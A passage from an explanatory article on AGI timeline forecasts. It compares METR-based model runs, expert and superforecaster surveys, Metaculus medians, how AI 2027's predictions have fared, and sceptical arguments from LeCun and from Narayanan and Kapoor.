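| The full model, filtered to match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

The filter runs many simulated futures and keeps only those in which AI speeds up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the model's probability of a speedup at least that large had been below 4%, so the February date comes from a small and unusual subset of the original simulations. Also requiring a speedup of only 1.2 times in May makes the date later, because many of the runs that reach 1.7 were growing too quickly.

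Several of the methods depend on data from Anthropic or on its employees' estimates, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Much of METR's evidence is unpublished, and Lorica reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration is only 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, it would account for a speedup of about 1.3 times, and the filter would select different futures. Lifland and his co-authors published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

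Mowshowitz (2026) shares their concern but gives lower odds. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

### Surveys and forecasting platforms

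Larger groups give much later dates. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. The median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Metaculus is a website that collects forecasts from anyone who wants to take part. Its figures below are from July 2026.

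| Forecast | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) | One system that passes a short list of tests, including a conversation test and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" (about 1,900) | One system that passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 2047 |
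| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Machines that can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047 |

Forecasts change with the definition of AGI, even when much the same people answer questions about different definitions. Metaculus's harder definition adds about four years. In the AI Impacts survey, the forecast for full automation of labour is 69 years later than the one for machines that outperform people at every task. Part of that gap is hard to justify, because such machines could presumably do every occupation too. Sarma and colleagues say that wording can move estimates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition is fixed.

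Different definitions don't explain the gap between the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. Beating a 90th-percentile professional should be easier than beating the top experts at virtually everything, yet the Institute's experts expect the easier milestone about two decades later than the AI Futures Project expects the harder one. METR's November report doesn't explain the gap either, because Kokotajlo already expected a Superhuman AI Researcher by about the end of 2028 when he forecast in August.

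Each group's assumptions make its own dates earlier, so they affect the gap in opposite directions. The AI Futures Project assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Its dates would be later if governments or companies intervened, so this assumption widens the gap. The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which its panel gives a median chance of 80%. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI reaches 50% only when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, which is later than 2050. This assumption therefore narrows the gap.

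The rest of the gap comes from disagreement about how AI will develop, especially whether AI will soon take over AI research. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### How earlier forecasts have done

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is unusually easy to check because it made dated predictions about measurable quantities. In a note added later, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later. For example, if a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and each later year 10%, 2027 is the most likely year, but the chance that AGI has arrived reaches 50% only at the end of 2030.

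*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that everything the scenario had predicted for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. The scenario came out in April, so a one-month delay means progress ran at roughly 80–85% of the predicted pace, though these predictions were the easiest to verify.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most qualitative predictions to be on schedule. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%. By July, more data had raised their main estimate to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70–90%.

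A critic quoted in a discussion on Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The figure for uplift, which is closer to real work, was only 17%. One of the scenario's authors replied that the leading AI companies' revenue had since risen above the prediction. Revenue is a useful check because it measures what customers pay, but it can also grow when a company has more computing power to sell.

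AI's contribution to research, or uplift, had been the quantity furthest behind the scenario. By November, Lifland and his co-authors calculated that it was five months ahead if METR was right. Uplift may really have grown that fast, but the forecasters had also lowered their estimates of past uplift, so some of the change may come from measurement.

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), drawing on The Guardian, reported that autonomous coding was now likely in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. By April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November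 revision brought the dates forward again. Revising a forecast when new evidence arrives is sensible, but shifts of several years within twelve months are a reason to give little weight to any single date.

Many other forecasts have been too low. Later leading models had longer measured horizons than METR's seven-month trend predicted. The Redwood Research writer who found horizons about 20 times longer on easily checked software tasks had expected them to be only four times longer. The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That makes the institute's late dates less convincing, though its experts could underestimate benchmark scores and still be right about how far those benchmarks are from AGI.

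Company forecasts may be too early. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but says the prediction is unlikely to come true and would have been better with intermediate milestones. Without those, outsiders can't tell whether such a forecast is on track until its date arrives.

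### Why sceptics reject the inference

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a system trained mainly on text doesn't learn enough about how the physical world works to plan in it. If he is right, time horizons on software tasks could keep doubling without leading to AGI.

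The usual answer is that language models don't have to become AGI themselves. Mowshowitz argues that a Superhuman AI Researcher could build better AI, which would quickly lead to systems that can do everything else. Such a researcher might find whatever LeCun thinks is missing. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether models have research taste, and the evidence on that conflicts. The August update cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on research-taste tasks with checkable answers. But in METR's November tests, models designed evaluations and researchers found none of them useful.

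In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may transform the economy, but expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had reorganised the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between developing AI methods, building products with them and adopting those products, each of which has its own limits. A hospital can't safely let a model prescribe drugs just because the model passes a medical exam, and a better exam score doesn't shorten the time needed to find out how it fails with real patients.

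On this view, even a correct forecast of time horizons is little help in predicting when AI will replace most workers. Malcolm Murray, a risk-management expert quoted by HotNews.ro, similarly expects "enormous inertia" in the real world to delay full social change. The slow growth in business adoption and the small effects on profits fit this argument.

Forecasters reply that an AI company doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt its models. It can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready, and the AI Futures Project's milestones depend mainly on what happens inside such companies. METR's findings at Anthropic support this, since research there appears to have sped up while the wider economy hardly changed. But experiments need computing power, and some ideas can't be judged until after a large training run. If these constraints limit AI companies the way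 adoption limits everyone else, forecast dates that depend on AI speeding up AI research will be too early.
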